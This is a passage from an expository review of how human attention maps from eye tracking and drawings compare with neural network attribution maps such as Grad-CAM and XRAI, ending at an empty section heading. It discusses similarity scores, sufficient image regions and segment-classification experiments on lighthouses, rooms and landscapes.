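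Gaze was about 1.5 standard deviations more explorative when people explained than when they named the object. Qi and colleagues suggest that an explanation has to cover more than a decision does. But naming took only about a second, and typing an explanation takes much longer, which gives people more time to look around. The instructions also included a sample explanation that listed an elephant's trunk, tusk and ear, which may have encouraged people to look for several parts.

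How explorative people's gaze was when naming hardly predicted how explorative it was when explaining. The correlation was .16, not significantly different from zero, though with about 60 people the true correlation could be as high as .4. Even so, a person's naming map is a poor substitute for their explaining map.

Qi and colleagues also compared gaze with maps from a ResNet-50. They used Grad-CAM and two versions of RISE, a method that hides random parts of a picture many times and records how the probability of the class changes. In line with Liu and colleagues' result, all the network maps resembled people's gaze more when people were explaining than when they were naming, especially for people with an explorative pattern. Qi and colleagues infer that attribution methods highlight everything relevant to a decision, as people do when they explain one.

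The similarity score may have contributed to this result. One of the two scores was cosine similarity:

$$\cos(X,Y) = \frac{X \cdot Y}{\lVert X\rVert\,\lVert Y\rVert}$$

Unlike the Pearson correlation, cosine similarity doesn't subtract each map's average, so it tends to be higher for broad maps. For example, two maps of four cells with weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding 1 to every weight raises it to .86, although the peaks are still in different places and the correlation remains −.33. The other score, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, can also make broad maps look more similar. Explaining may therefore produce more similar maps partly because it spreads people's gaze more widely.

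In a control analysis, hand-made outlines of the objects were more similar to people's explorative gaze during explanation than Grad-CAM maps were, and about as similar as maps from the standard version of RISE. Only the corrected version of RISE, which compensates for uneven coverage by the random masks, produced maps that were more similar to this gaze than the outlines were. Much of the agreement between a network map and this kind of gaze may therefore also come simply from both being on the object.

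### Human maps as ground truth

Despite these problems, researchers often judge network maps against human maps. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark for doing this, assuming that a good attribution method should identify important features much as people do. They argue that eye tracking is more objective than manual selection, and that because network maps are meant to explain, researchers should compare them with people's gaze during explanation.

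For the benchmark, Yang and colleagues added 42 people to the original 20 and had everyone explain the photographs. Two computer vision specialists rated how well each explanation would teach someone to recognise the class. Explanations from people with an explorative gaze pattern received higher ratings, so the benchmark used only those people's fixations. Yang and colleagues also trained a network, the Human Saliency Imitator, to predict such fixation maps for new photographs. RISE scored better than Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation when compared against the network's predictions.

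The later analysis of the same data by Qi and colleagues shows how much this standard depends on what counts as a good explanation. The specialists gave explorative people's explanations an average of 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, and focused people's 3.7. But when other people guessed the class from the explanations alone, they were right for 63 percent of the focused group's explanations and 53 percent of the explorative group's. If Yang and colleagues had used this test, they would have had reason to keep the fixations they left out. Qi and colleagues propose different benchmarks for different purposes.

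Predicting human maps doesn't remove their errors. Qi and colleagues report that the imitator's maps correlated at .88 with real human maps on photographs held back from training. It therefore reproduces people's gaze well, including any glances at irrelevant objects, and can do so for thousands of pictures.

There is a good argument for using human maps to test plausibility, meaning whether a network map makes sense to people. Müller and colleagues cite evidence that people may lose trust in a network that uses areas they find senseless, even if it performs well. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether people are right about which areas they use themselves. If they wrongly believe that the coast is irrelevant, they will leave it out of their drawings, and those drawings will correctly predict that they find a network map highlighting the coast strange.

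The same drawing is a poor standard for judging which areas contain the most information about the class. Finding those areas requires testing them directly, as Rong and colleagues did for gaze with their retraining test. The drawing is also the wrong standard for judging what a network used, although Stefani and colleagues still treated gaze as ground truth for that in 2026.

Even to measure plausibility, researchers have to decide which human task to use. Yang and colleagues chose explanation because network maps are meant to explain. Qi and colleagues point out that researchers could also justify using gaze during classification, since a network map shows which areas contributed to a classification. In their data, every attribution method would score lower by that standard, even though the network, people and photographs would be the same.

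## Why a similarity score fits all three readings

A comparison of attention maps involves four sets of image areas: those the network used, those its map marks, those people used, and those their map marks. Researchers can compare only the two maps, so every similarity score has the form

$$s = s(M_N, M_P)$$

where $M_N$ is the network map and $M_P$ the human map. The areas that the network and people really used don't appear in the formula, and neither do the areas that identify the class. The three readings differ only in what they assume about these missing quantities.

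Most scores, including the Dice score, the Pearson correlation and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, also stay the same when researchers swap the two maps. The Kullback-Leibler divergence does change, but only because researchers choose one map as the reference before they calculate it, so they can't use the result to check whether they chose the right one.

### A lighthouse in 100 cells

Suppose a photograph of a lighthouse is divided into 100 cells and each map marks five of them. The human map marks four cells around the lamp room and one halfway down the tower. The network map marks the same cell halfway down and four cells at the base, where the tower meets the rocks. The maps share one cell, so the Dice score is 2 × 1 / (5 + 5) = .2. If each map marked five cells at random, the score would average .05.

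The upper cells are the five on the human map, and the lower cells are the five on the network map. If the upper cells identify the lighthouse and the network used the lower ones, the network is at fault. It might also label a photograph of a harbour wall on similar rocks as a lighthouse.

But the network may have used the upper cells, just as people did, and the score may be low only because the attribution method put the weight too far down.

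Another possibility is that the lower cells identify the class better than the lamp room does. From a distance, the lamp room could belong to a control tower, but a thick tower rising from rocks by the sea is nearly always a lighthouse. If the network used the lower cells, it relied on the better evidence, and its map shows this correctly. People marked the lamp room because they believe it makes a lighthouse recognisable.

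The table lists these cases and one more:

| Cells that identify the class | Cells the network used | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | Lower | The network |
| Upper | Upper | The attribution method |
| Lower | Lower | The human map |
| Lower | Upper | All three |

All four rows have the same pair of maps, so the Dice score is .2 in each row. Any other similarity score would also be the same across the rows.

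In the last row, the network relies on the less informative cells and people mark those cells too, but the attribution method misplaces the weight and happens to highlight the more informative ones. With a third candidate area, exactly two of the readings can be true. For example, if the upper cells identify the class but the network used the sea, the network and its map are wrong, while people are right.

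The table leaves out whether people used the upper or the lower cells. Including this doubles the number of possible situations to eight without changing the score.

The cause can also vary between photographs. If an average of .2 over 20 photographs came from ten in which the network relied on the shoreline and ten in which the method misplaced the weight, neither reading would be true of the whole set.

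### Agreement on the wrong object

A high score is just as ambiguous. Suppose a bright red boat is moored in front of the lighthouse. People recognise the lighthouse at a glance and then look at the boat, so their map marks five cells on the boat. The network used the tower, but its attribution method favours strong edges, such as the boat's, so its map also marks five cells, four of them the same. The Dice score is .8, although both maps miss what led to the answer.

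The score would also be .8 if the network had really used the boat, perhaps because many lighthouses in its training photographs had boats nearby. In that case, the network would have learned a shortcut, and comparison with the human map would make that shortcut look sensible.

This example is invented, and in the lighthouse study Grad-CAM ignored such boats. Something similar could still happen, because conspicuous things attract the attention of both people and networks. According to the literature review by Müller and colleagues, networks seem to respond to edges, brightness and colour, not only to the object that defines the class.

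### When several areas are each enough

A low score can occur even when nothing is wrong, although all three readings assume otherwise. For example, the upper cells and the lower cells may each be enough to recognise the lighthouse. If people use the upper cells and the network uses the lower ones, both maps can be accurate and still have a Dice score of .2.

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, investigated how often networks have such alternatives. They divided photographs into 49 square patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that are enough for a network, much as Carter and colleagues did with pixels. A set counted as enough if it preserved at least 90 percent of the confidence the network had when shown the whole picture. In a photograph of a goldfinch, the network VGG recognised the bird confidently from each of three different regions. Two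 ordinary attribution maps of the same decision might not have revealed this.

Trying every combination of 49 patches would take too long, so the researchers started from the patches with the most weight on an attribution map and added one at a time, keeping the 15 most promising combinations at each step. They did this for the 50,000 photographs that ImageNet reserves for testing. VGG had an average of 1.87 sufficient areas per photograph if the areas could not overlap, and 4.51 if they could share one patch. For ResNet-50, the averages were 1.73 and 3.41.

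Shitole and colleagues round the VGG figures to two and five, but they also report that 79 percent of the photographs had only one area when overlap was forbidden, and about 18 percent had two or more. These percentages imply an average of roughly 1.2, not the reported 1.87. The paper also gives two as the most common number, which can't be right if 79 percent had one.

Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, repeated the search on 3,923 ImageNet photographs and compared it with their own method, MultEx. MultEx isn't tied to a fixed grid, and it accepts an area only if the network's top answer remains the same. Shitole's definition requires enough confidence in the original class, even if another class scores higher. The table gives the share of photographs with at least two areas that don't overlap, calculated from the counts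 in the two papers:

| Search method | Network | What an area must achieve | Two or more areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shitole and colleagues | VGG | 90% of the original confidence | 18% |
| The same method, run by Chockler and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 90% of the original confidence | 30% |
| MultEx | ResNet-50 | 90% of the original confidence and the same top answer | 48% |
| MultEx | ResNet-50 | The same top answer | 92% |

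The share ranges from 18 to 92 percent, depending on what counts as enough. The true share may be higher under each definition, because a search can miss some areas. Even at 18 percent, the network could have reached its answer from either of two separate areas in nearly one photograph in five.

Some of these places may be unsuitable for the network to rely on. Chockler and colleagues show a photograph of a tennis player that ResNet-50 classifies as "tennis racket". Two small areas that include part of the racket were each enough for this answer, with a confidence of about .23. Part of the player's shorts was also enough, with a slightly higher confidence of .25. If people marked the racket and the network map marked the shorts, both maps could be accurate, but the network would still be relying on an unsuitable area.

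Different networks also use such alternatives differently. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, studied 13 networks of similar size and accuracy. Some, including most convolutional networks, were "disjunctive", meaning that a few patches were enough to make them confident and several different combinations worked. Others, such as most ordinary vision transformers, were "compositional", meaning that they built up an answer from more patches and lost only a little confidence when one was removed. These are tendencies over 5,000 photographs, and any of the networks might behave either way on a single photograph.

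The researchers then showed each network the areas marked on another network's map. Areas from older convolutional networks worked well for all the networks, but areas from ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, worked much less well for the older ones. Jiang and colleagues infer that the older networks use fewer features, probably a subset of those the newer ones use. If networks of similar accuracy differ in this way, a difference between a network and a person need not mean that either is wrong.

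Averaging the answers of three of these networks raised accuracy to 82.9 percent, from 82.1 percent for the best of the three. The gain is consistent with the networks using different valid clues, but averaging often helps networks of the same design too.

### What each reading predicts

Müller and colleagues argue that similarity alone can't resolve the ambiguity, and that people and networks must classify images from the mapped areas. In an experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the results depended on which network supplied the areas and which one classified them. A Dice score between the same two maps can't show this dependence, because it is identical in both directions.

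Three assumptions turn the readings into predictions. A frozen network should do best with the areas it used. A retrained network should do best with the areas that contain the most information about the class. New viewers, who haven't seen the whole photograph, should do best with the areas that contain the most information people can recognise.

Take the first row of the lighthouse table, where the upper cells identify the class and the network used the lower ones. New viewers and a retrained network should then do better with the upper cells, which form the human segment. The frozen network should do better with the lower cells, which form the network segment. The same steps give the other predictions. Each cell below names the segment that should lead to more correct answers:

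| Reading | New viewers | Frozen network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network uses unsuitable areas | Human | Network | Human |
| The attribution method misreports | Human | Human | Human |
| People are wrong about which areas matter | Network | Network | Network |
| Nobody is wrong | Both work | Both work | Both work |

If human segments work better for new viewers, the frozen network's results distinguish between the first two readings. A test with people alone couldn't do this, because both readings predict the same result for them. If everything is wrong at once, as in the last row of the lighthouse table, new viewers and the retrained network should do better with the network segment, and the frozen network should do better with the human one.

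These predictions are only probable. Under the first reading, for example, a retrained network may still do better with the network segments if the unsuitable area is a shortcut that also works on the test photographs.

Under the third reading, new viewers may not benefit from the better area. They might be unable to interpret it, as with the scattered pixels in the study by Carter and colleagues. Or they might share the mistaken belief about lamp rooms and answer "lighthouse" when they see one. Those answers would be correct as long as none of the pictures showed a control tower.

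The prediction for the second reading depends on which evidence the network actually used. If the method was wrong and the network had used the sea, the frozen network would do badly with both segments.

The network may do badly with small segments, even perfectly accurate ones. Across the 13 networks that Jiang and colleagues studied, the average sufficient area ranged from 5.5 to 8.8 of the 49 patches, or about 11 to 18 percent of the picture. A segment that takes up 5 percent of the picture covers only about two and a half patches. The useful result is therefore which kind of segment the network handles better.

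Networks can also react to tiny changes at the edge of a segment. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025), a classifier recognised a ladybug from a whole photograph and from part of it, but when 20 more pixels were added to the part, its answer changed to a young newt. One photograph is therefore weak evidence for any of the readings, and the predictions make more sense as averages over many photographs.

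### When the network does better on areas its map left out

The strongest evidence against an attribution method is that a frozen network does better with the segments people chose than with those the method chose. Suppose the network gives "lighthouse" a probability of .6 when it sees only the upper cells, which people chose, and .1 when it sees only the lower cells, which the method chose. People who knew nothing about the network would have found more useful areas than a method with access to it, as happened with the object detectors that Liu and colleagues tested.

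Neither of the other two readings predicts this result on its own. If the network relied on unsuitable areas and its map were accurate, the network should do well with those areas, even if they look senseless. If people were wrong about which areas matter, the cells they picked should not help the network more than its own cells do.

Shitole and colleagues found something similar without human maps. Their search found a sufficient area of at most ten patches for about 80 percent of photographs, but Grad-CAM's top ten patches were sufficient for only about half. For many of the rest, Grad-CAM's ranking had therefore missed a combination that would have worked.

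Even so, an accurate map can produce the same pattern, because an area may matter in the whole picture without being enough by itself. Consider a network with the score

$$y = \max(0.9\,tb,\; 0.6\,l)$$

where $t$, $b$ and $l$ are 1 if the middle of the tower, its base and the lamp room are visible, and 0 otherwise. With everything visible, the score is .9. Covering the middle or the base lowers it to .6, while covering the lamp room changes nothing. An accurate map of this decision therefore marks the middle and the base and leaves out the lamp room.

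Now suppose that each part takes up five cells and a segment has room for only one part. The base alone scores 0 and the lamp room alone scores .6, so the network does better with an area that its map correctly left out. Researchers can check for this problem by repeating the test with larger segments, because a ten-cell segment could include both the middle and the base, which together would score .9.

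### Whether better scores or more methods would be enough

A more sensitive score would not separate the three readings, because any score or combination of scores calculated from the two maps must be the same in every row of the lighthouse table. It could describe the mismatch more precisely. If network maps were always shifted downwards by the same distance, researchers would suspect the attribution method, but a network that relied on the bases of towers could produce the same shift.

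Using more attribution methods is more promising. If two methods disagree about the same decision, at least one of them gives an incomplete picture, and if many agree, the result is less likely to come from an error peculiar to one method. However, many methods use the same gradients and may share their errors. Their agreement also doesn't show whether the areas that the network or people attend to are suitable.

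Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that two models can receive the same attribution from a method such as Integrated Gradients yet react quite differently when the input changes, and that models with different attributions can react identically.

The tiny network used earlier to explain Integrated Gradients shows how this happens. It outputs 1 for every input of 1 or more, and an input of 2 gets a credit of 1. An input of 2 also gets a credit of 1 in a network that halves its input. If the input rises to 2.1, the halving network's output rises too, but the first network's output stays at 1. The credit can't reveal this difference, but running both networks on the new input does. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend defining the question and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs.

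An experiment by Shitole and colleagues suggests that this matters in practice. Sixty students saw ten photographs and had to say which of two partly covered versions of each the network would recognise more confidently. Students who had a Grad-CAM map got 5.3 right on average, where guessing would give 5. Those who had a diagram of several sufficient areas got 8.6. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) adds that Grad-CAM maps did not significantly change performance compared with no explanation, and if anything made it slightly worse. The diagram had an obvious advantage, since it included the network's confidence for many partial pictures, obtained by running the network on them. This is close to what the students had to predict.

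Besides classifying segments, researchers could get such information by covering the rocks, like the lips in the skin disease example, and seeing whether the answer changes. If it stays the same, the map may be wrong, or the lamp room may have been enough without the rocks.

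## What happened when people and a network classified the same image segments

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller and colleagues ran the kind of test they had called for. They cut small segments out of the 60 photographs from their earlier study and gave them both to people who had never seen the photographs and to the ResNet-152 whose maps had supplied half of the segments.

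In practice, people see a map together with the whole picture, but testing maps that way reveals little about which areas are useful. Müller and colleagues report that Chu and colleagues (2020) and Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found that such maps did not help people classify images, whether the maps marked relevant or irrelevant areas, presumably because people could just look at the picture. When a mask covers 95 percent of the picture, people have to rely on what the map selected. Lu and colleagues (2021) had already tested people with segments from four attribution methods. People classified more accurately when a method produced connected areas than when it scattered pixels, and people's results did not match those of automated fidelity metrics.

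### The segments and the tasks

Each photograph yielded four segments, one each from gaze-pointing, drawing, Grad-CAM and XRAI, for a total of 240. Each segment covered 5 percent of its photograph. In the first experiment, 24 people saw all the segments in four blocks, one for each source, and each person saw the blocks in a different one of the 24 possible orders. The instructions mentioned AI explanations but not that other people had produced half of the segments.

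In each trial, a class name such as "desert" appeared for one second, followed by a segment. People pressed one key if the name matched the segment and another if it did not, as quickly and accurately as they could. Half of the names did not match.

In this experiment, the false name shown before a segment could be any of the other five classes, so people could often answer by exclusion. Someone who can't tell that a dark square is a computer screen can still tell that it isn't a desert. People rejected false names very accurately whatever the segment showed. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 24 new people, in which a false name was always the other class of the same type. The pairs were lighthouse and windmill, office and dining room, and desert and wheat field.

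Afterwards, 32 people from the two experiments saw every segment again next to its correct name and rated from 1 to 10 how well it depicted the class.

### How well people recognised the segments

The table gives the error rates from both experiments, with the response times from the second one and the ratings:

| Photographs | Source | Errors, first experiment | Errors, second experiment | Response time | Rating |
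|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Gaze | 3.1% | 4.0% | 900 ms | 9.4 |
| Objects | Drawing | 4.2% | 4.2% | 828 ms | 9.7 |
| Objects | Grad-CAM | 11.9% | 15.0% | 1,059 ms | 6.7 |
| Objects | XRAI | 9.2% | 7.5% | 947 ms | 8.6 |
| Indoor scenes | Gaze | 4.9% | 6.2% | 1,026 ms | 7.0 |
| Indoor scenes | Drawing | 4.9% | 9.0% | 995 ms | 6.8 |
| Indoor scenes | Grad-CAM | 5.4% | 6.0% | 976 ms | 7.2 |
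| Indoor scenes | XRAI | 12.5% | 16.2% | 1,292 ms | 4.5 |
| Landscapes | Gaze | 10.0% | 12.9% | 1,014 ms | 7.2 |
| Landscapes | Drawing | 12.1% | 10.4% | 947 ms | 7.0 |
| Landscapes | Grad-CAM | 11.3% | 15.0% | 1,002 ms | 7.0 |
| Landscapes | XRAI | 17.9% | 19.4% | 1,088 ms | 5.7 |

In the second experiment, people made fewer errors overall with gaze (7.7 percent) and drawings (7.8) than with Grad-CAM (12.0) and XRAI (14.4). But Müller and colleagues warn against such general statements, because Grad-CAM and XRAI performed poorly on different photographs.

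People chose between two answers, so a guess would be right half the time, and the error rates understate how often people failed to recognise a segment. If they guessed whenever they failed, an error rate of 15.0 percent means they did not recognise about 30 percent of the segments. For drawings of objects, the same calculation gives about 8 percent.

People made significantly more errors on objects with Grad-CAM than with any other source. They also took almost a quarter of a second longer with Grad-CAM than with drawings. Grad-CAM's disadvantage affected most of the lighthouse and windmill photographs, while XRAI's smaller disadvantage came from only two photographs.

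Indoor scenes gave the opposite result. People recognised rooms as well from Grad-CAM segments as from human ones, but made far more errors with XRAI segments. Müller and colleagues noticed that Grad-CAM often selected the dishes on a dining table, which show what the room is for, while XRAI selected things like table legs and windows, which both kinds of room have.

On landscapes, XRAI again led to more errors than the human segments did. Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from any other source.

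For a given type of photograph, segments with higher ratings mostly had lower error rates, but ratings are a poor guide to error rates across types. People rated gaze segments of landscapes slightly higher than gaze segments of indoor scenes (7.2 against 7.0), even though they made twice as many errors with the landscapes. Perhaps a patch of yellow ground looks like a good picture of a desert when people see the word "desert" next to it.

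Everyone saw four segments of each photograph, which is one weakness of the design. Müller and colleagues balanced the order of the sources but acknowledge that practice may have influenced responses to some photographs more than others. Someone who had seen the top of a windmill might later have recognised its base more easily. If so, the true disadvantage of Grad-CAM on objects is larger than the measured one.

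### How well the network recognised them

For the network, the researchers turned every pixel outside the segment black and left the network itself unchanged, so this was a frozen-network test. They used two measures. Top-5 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the correct class was among the network's five most likely ones, out of 365. The other measure is the average probability that the network gave to the correct class. In the results from Müller and colleagues, top-5 accuracy comes first in each cell and the probability second:

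| Source | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | .35 / .047 | .00 / .000 | .05 / .007 |
| Drawing | .80 / .238 | .00 / .001 | .15 / .012 |
| Grad-CAM | .30 / .046 | .00 / .001 | .15 / .013 |
| XRAI | .50 / .161 | .00 / .002 | .00 / .008 |

Müller and colleagues had expected the network to do better with segments from its own maps than with human ones. Instead, it did best with people's drawings. Of the 20 photographs of objects, it recognised 16 from drawings, 10 from XRAI, 7 from gaze and 6 from Grad-CAM.

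The researchers report no significance tests for the network, but the totals are enough for a rough one. Drawings and Grad-CAM segments came from the same photographs, so the test compares the number of photographs the network recognised only from the drawing with the number it recognised only from Grad-CAM. In the case least favourable to the drawings, these numbers are 14 and 4. If both sources were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 3 percent of the time, so the advantage of drawings over Grad-CAM is probably real. The gap between XRAI and Grad-CAM could easily be due to chance, even if the network recognised from XRAI every photograph it recognised from Grad-CAM.

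This affects one of the study's main claims, that people and the network "largely agreed" about the two attribution methods. At 5 percent, the agreement is that the network recognised four more objects with XRAI than with Grad-CAM, and three more landscapes with Grad-CAM than with XRAI. Neither difference is statistically reliable. For indoor scenes, where people had the clearest difficulty with XRAI, the network recognised nothing from any source.

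The researchers also write that the network classified segments from the attribution methods better than gaze segments. The difference is tiny, since the totals of correct classifications over all 60 photographs were 10 for XRAI, 9 for Grad-CAM and 8 for gaze.

Because the network recognised so little from segments covering 5 percent of the photograph, the researchers enlarged them in steps of 5 percentage points, up to 50 percent. The human maps limited this comparison because, for objects, people's gaze covered 10 percent of the picture in only 5 of the 20 photographs, and 20 percent in none.

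The network classified indoor scenes much more accurately as segments got larger. XRAI became the best source at a segment size of about 25 percent, and top-5 accuracy reached .9 with segments larger than 30 percent. Drawings came second and Grad-CAM third. Accuracy also rose with size for landscapes, where drawings and the two attribution methods differed fairly little. Gaze segments gave the worst results throughout.

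For objects, accuracy fell as the drawing and XRAI segments grew, and it stayed low for Grad-CAM at every size. Müller and colleagues conclude that areas outside the defining object tended to make classification harder. But the decline for drawings may come from a change in which photographs were averaged, since only 12 object photographs had large enough drawn areas at 10 percent, and only 6 at 20 percent. XRAI's decline can't have this cause, because all 20 photographs remained in the comparison.

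Müller and colleagues conclude that interpretability depends on the photograph, on where the segment comes from and on who classifies it. They don't ask which of the three readings fits each type of photograph, but their data allow some tentative answers.

### Lighthouses and windmills

For objects, the second reading fits best, at least when the network map comes from Grad-CAM. People made fewer errors, and the network gave more correct answers, with segments from human drawings than with Grad-CAM segments. We would expect this if the network used much the same areas as people and Grad-CAM marked others. Under either of the other readings, the network should have done better with the Grad-CAM segments.

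Müller and colleagues come close to this conclusion. They describe many Grad-CAM segments as badly positioned because the segments showed the lower part of the building and left out the more informative top. They also compare the success of the drawings with Liu and colleagues' finding that human gaze can be more faithful to a network than the network's own attribution maps, although that finding held only for object detectors.

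An accurate map could also produce this pattern if the network needs more of the object than a 5 percent segment can show. Larger segments should solve that problem, but the network still did badly with Grad-CAM segments when they covered half of the photograph. This makes the explanation less likely. It is still possible, because the network also did worse with larger XRAI segments, so partly masked photographs may cause errors for other reasons.

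The gaze segments are harder to reconcile with the second reading. People recognised objects equally well from gaze and drawing segments, which shared about 60 percent of their pixels. Yet the network recognised only 7 objects from gaze segments, less than half as many as from drawings and about as many as from Grad-CAM. If the network simply used the same areas as people, it should have recognised objects well from both kinds of human segment.

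Müller and colleagues suspect that the shape of the gaze segments caused the network's trouble with them. The segments are separate blobs with sharp edges, which people could ignore but the network perhaps could not. This is plausible, but they saw widely spread blobs mainly in indoor scenes and landscapes, where the network had trouble with almost all segments. The large difference between gaze and drawings appeared on objects, where people's gaze was much more concentrated.

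Another possibility is that the network needs most of a drawing to recognize it. Gaze segments lacked about 40 percent of the drawn area, and Grad-CAM segments about 47 percent. If losing that much prevents recognition, the network would fail with both, however the segments were chosen. The poor result for Grad-CAM would then still show that its segments lack something the network can use, but it would not show that the network ignored the areas they contain.

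The evidence against the first reading is stronger than the evidence for the second. A network that recognised lighthouses mainly by the rocks or the shoreline should have failed on the drawings, since people had left out most of the surroundings. But the network had the right class among its top five for 16 of the 20 drawn segments. It may still use the shoreline when it is visible, but it usually doesn't need to.

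These results give little support to the third reading. New viewers did best with human segments, and the network did best with drawings. It recognised three more objects from XRAI than from gaze, but chance could easily explain that difference. But in the guessing game by Zhang and colleagues, one network's choice of patches worked better than people's, perhaps because a patch of silk is harder to recognise without context than the top of a windmill.

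### Offices and dining rooms

The network failed to recognise any of the 80 segments that showed 5 percent of an indoor scene, so these results can't be used to rank the sources of the segments or to determine what the network used. They also aren't evidence that the attribution methods are inaccurate, because segments chosen with a perfectly accurate map would probably have failed too. If a network recognises an office from a desk, a chair and a screen together, it can't do so from one-twentieth of the scene.

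The results from human viewers rule out a simple version of the third reading, in which people marked the wrong parts of a room. If they had, new viewers should have done clearly better with the areas from at least one attribution method. Instead, viewers did about equally well with gaze and Grad-CAM, and much worse with XRAI. In the second experiment, they made somewhat more errors with drawings than with Grad-CAM (9.0 against 6.0 percent), but the difference was not significant. People also rated the drawings slightly lower.

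Grad-CAM did surprisingly well, given that its maps of these rooms overlapped only modestly with people's (Dice scores were about .3). New viewers could apparently identify a dining room from the plates as easily as from what other people had marked. A room has several good clues for a human viewer, so two maps can differ without either being a bad choice.

With the larger segments, the network's performance did differ by source, but the direction of the difference depended on the attribution method. The network did better with XRAI segments than with drawings, so XRAI seems to have found areas that the network uses and people underrate. It did worse with Grad-CAM segments than with drawings, which suggests that the Grad-CAM map is misleading. Both maps explain the same decisions by the same network, so a researcher who had tested only one method could have supported either the first or the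 second reading, depending on the method.

Müller and colleagues write that larger segments reversed their conclusion that XRAI is hard to interpret for indoor scenes. But that conclusion came from people, who saw only the 5 percent segments, so the experiment did not test how well people recognise scenes from larger ones. An XRAI segment that covers 30 percent of an office may contain the whole desk and two chairs, and people might recognise it as easily as the network did. Or they might still do better with other areas of the same size.

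### Deserts and wheat fields

Human and network maps overlapped least for landscapes, where Grad-CAM maps and human drawings had a Dice score of .06, about chance level. If low overlap meant that one of the maps had missed the important area, segments from that map should have been much harder to recognise.

People found segments from the human and network maps about equally hard to classify. In the second experiment, their error rates were 15.0 percent with Grad-CAM, 12.9 percent with gaze and 10.4 percent with drawings, and the differences were not significant. Response times and ratings were also similar. The network recognised three landscapes from Grad-CAM segments and three from drawings. Most likely, a landscape such as a desert has many areas that are enough to identify it, and the human and network maps selected different ones. Müller and colleagues had predicted something like this,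 because the features that define a landscape extend over most of the picture.

Grad-CAM and human segments may still differ in quality. The error rates correspond to about 72 wrong answers with Grad-CAM and 50 with drawings, out of 480 each. This gap might have been significant if the researchers had planned only this comparison, but they compared every pair of sources and corrected for the number of tests. In the first experiment, however, Grad-CAM's error rate lay between those of the two human sources. Averaged over both experiments, it was about two percentage points higher than either of theirs, so any real disadvantage is probably small.

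Some parts of a landscape are also more useful than others for recognizing it. People's error rate was 19.4 percent with XRAI, significantly higher than with gaze or drawings, although Müller and colleagues had expected no differences between the four sources. XRAI sometimes selected a tree in a wheat field, but a tree doesn't distinguish a wheat field from many other places. The useful areas therefore seem to be in the sand or the wheat rather than in the separate objects.

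Even with the good segments, people failed to recognise about a fifth of the landscapes from drawings and a quarter from gaze, after allowing for guesses. A small patch of pale ground can be hard to identify, wherever in the picture it comes from.

The network's results with larger segments also suggest that useful information is widely spread, because segments based on drawings, Grad-CAM and XRAI led to similar accuracy until they covered about a third of the picture. Beyond that, drawings fell behind both attribution methods. People may overlook something the network uses, but a problem with the data may explain the gap instead. Müller and colleagues state that all 20 landscapes had drawn areas large enough for segments of 50 percent, but Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2024) published area sizes for the same drawings, and the smallest covered only 30.9 percent of the photograph.

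The two statements can't both be right. If the published sizes are correct, some of the larger "drawing" segments must have included areas that nobody had drawn around. Classification of the drawing segments stopped improving at a size of around 30 percent, close to the size at which the first of these photographs would have run out of drawn area.

### High overlap and poor segments

Across the three types of photograph, the results were almost the reverse of what one would expect if similarity measured a map's quality. Grad-CAM overlapped most with drawings on objects, with a Dice score of .53, but people's error rate there was 10.8 percentage points higher with Grad-CAM than with drawings, the largest gap of the three. On indoor scenes, the Dice score was .31 and the error rate was 3.0 points lower with Grad-CAM. On landscapes, the Dice score was .06 and the error rate was 4.6 points higher.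 Compared with gaze, Grad-CAM led to an error rate 11.0 points higher on objects, almost the same on indoor scenes and 2.1 points higher on landscapes.

A likely reason is that useful information is concentrated in a small area in some images and spread out in others. The top of a windmill takes up little space, so a segment can include half of what people drew and still miss the blades. In a wheat field, a segment can miss everything people drew and still show plenty of wheat. The same amount of overlap can therefore affect classification quite differently from one image to another.

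Three types of photograph are too few to establish a general rule. It would be more informative to check, within each type, whether photographs with higher overlap also had more recognisable segments. Müller and colleagues considered a related analysis, correlating people's performance with the network's, but decided against it because 20 photographs per type are too few for a stable result and pooling the types could produce a misleading correlation. People and the network both did well on objects and poorly on landscapes, so their pooled results would correlate even if they had trouble with different photographs within each type.

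The choice of photographs may also have made Grad-CAM look worse than it is. Lighthouses and windmills are tall buildings with the most informative part at the top, so a method that tends to mark the lower part does badly on all of them. Müller and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM might have done better on objects whose parts are all similarly informative. XRAI might have done better on rooms that can be identified by a single object, such as a kitchen with a stove.

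### Related and later experiments

No one seems to have published a direct replication, so the results still depend on one network and 60 photographs. Other researchers have designed related tests that avoid some of the difficulties.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment that showed people and networks greyscale pictures in which only the most important parts of an object were visible, as ranked by people or by networks. The visible share ranged from 1 to 100 percent of the pixels in the importance map. A scrambled version of the image, rather than plain black, filled the rest of the picture, which made the edges of the visible parts less conspicuous. Each of the 199 participants saw a given picture only once, so nobody could recognise a less revealing segment from having seen a better one. The researchers measured each person's performance relative to their performance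 on complete pictures.

*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) reverses the procedure by hiding part of the picture. The researchers covered about a third of each of 200 images with a soft-edged black mask in one of three positions. Sixty people and several vision-language models described the masked images, and the researchers compared these descriptions with descriptions of the complete images. If hiding the left side changes people's descriptions but not a model's, the two depend on different areas. This test needs no attribution method, so a mismatch can't come from a misleading network map. But because the masks are so large, the test can only roughly locate the important areas.

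In a later study, *The Trade-off Between Precision and Robustness in Explainable AI*, Müller examined how people judge explanations that use example snippets to show which concept a network relied on. People rated more general snippets significantly lower than ones that precisely matched the image. But a network may need a fairly general concept of windmills to recognise their many different forms, so a low rating does not necessarily mean the explanation is wrong.

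## What a classification test can and cannot separate

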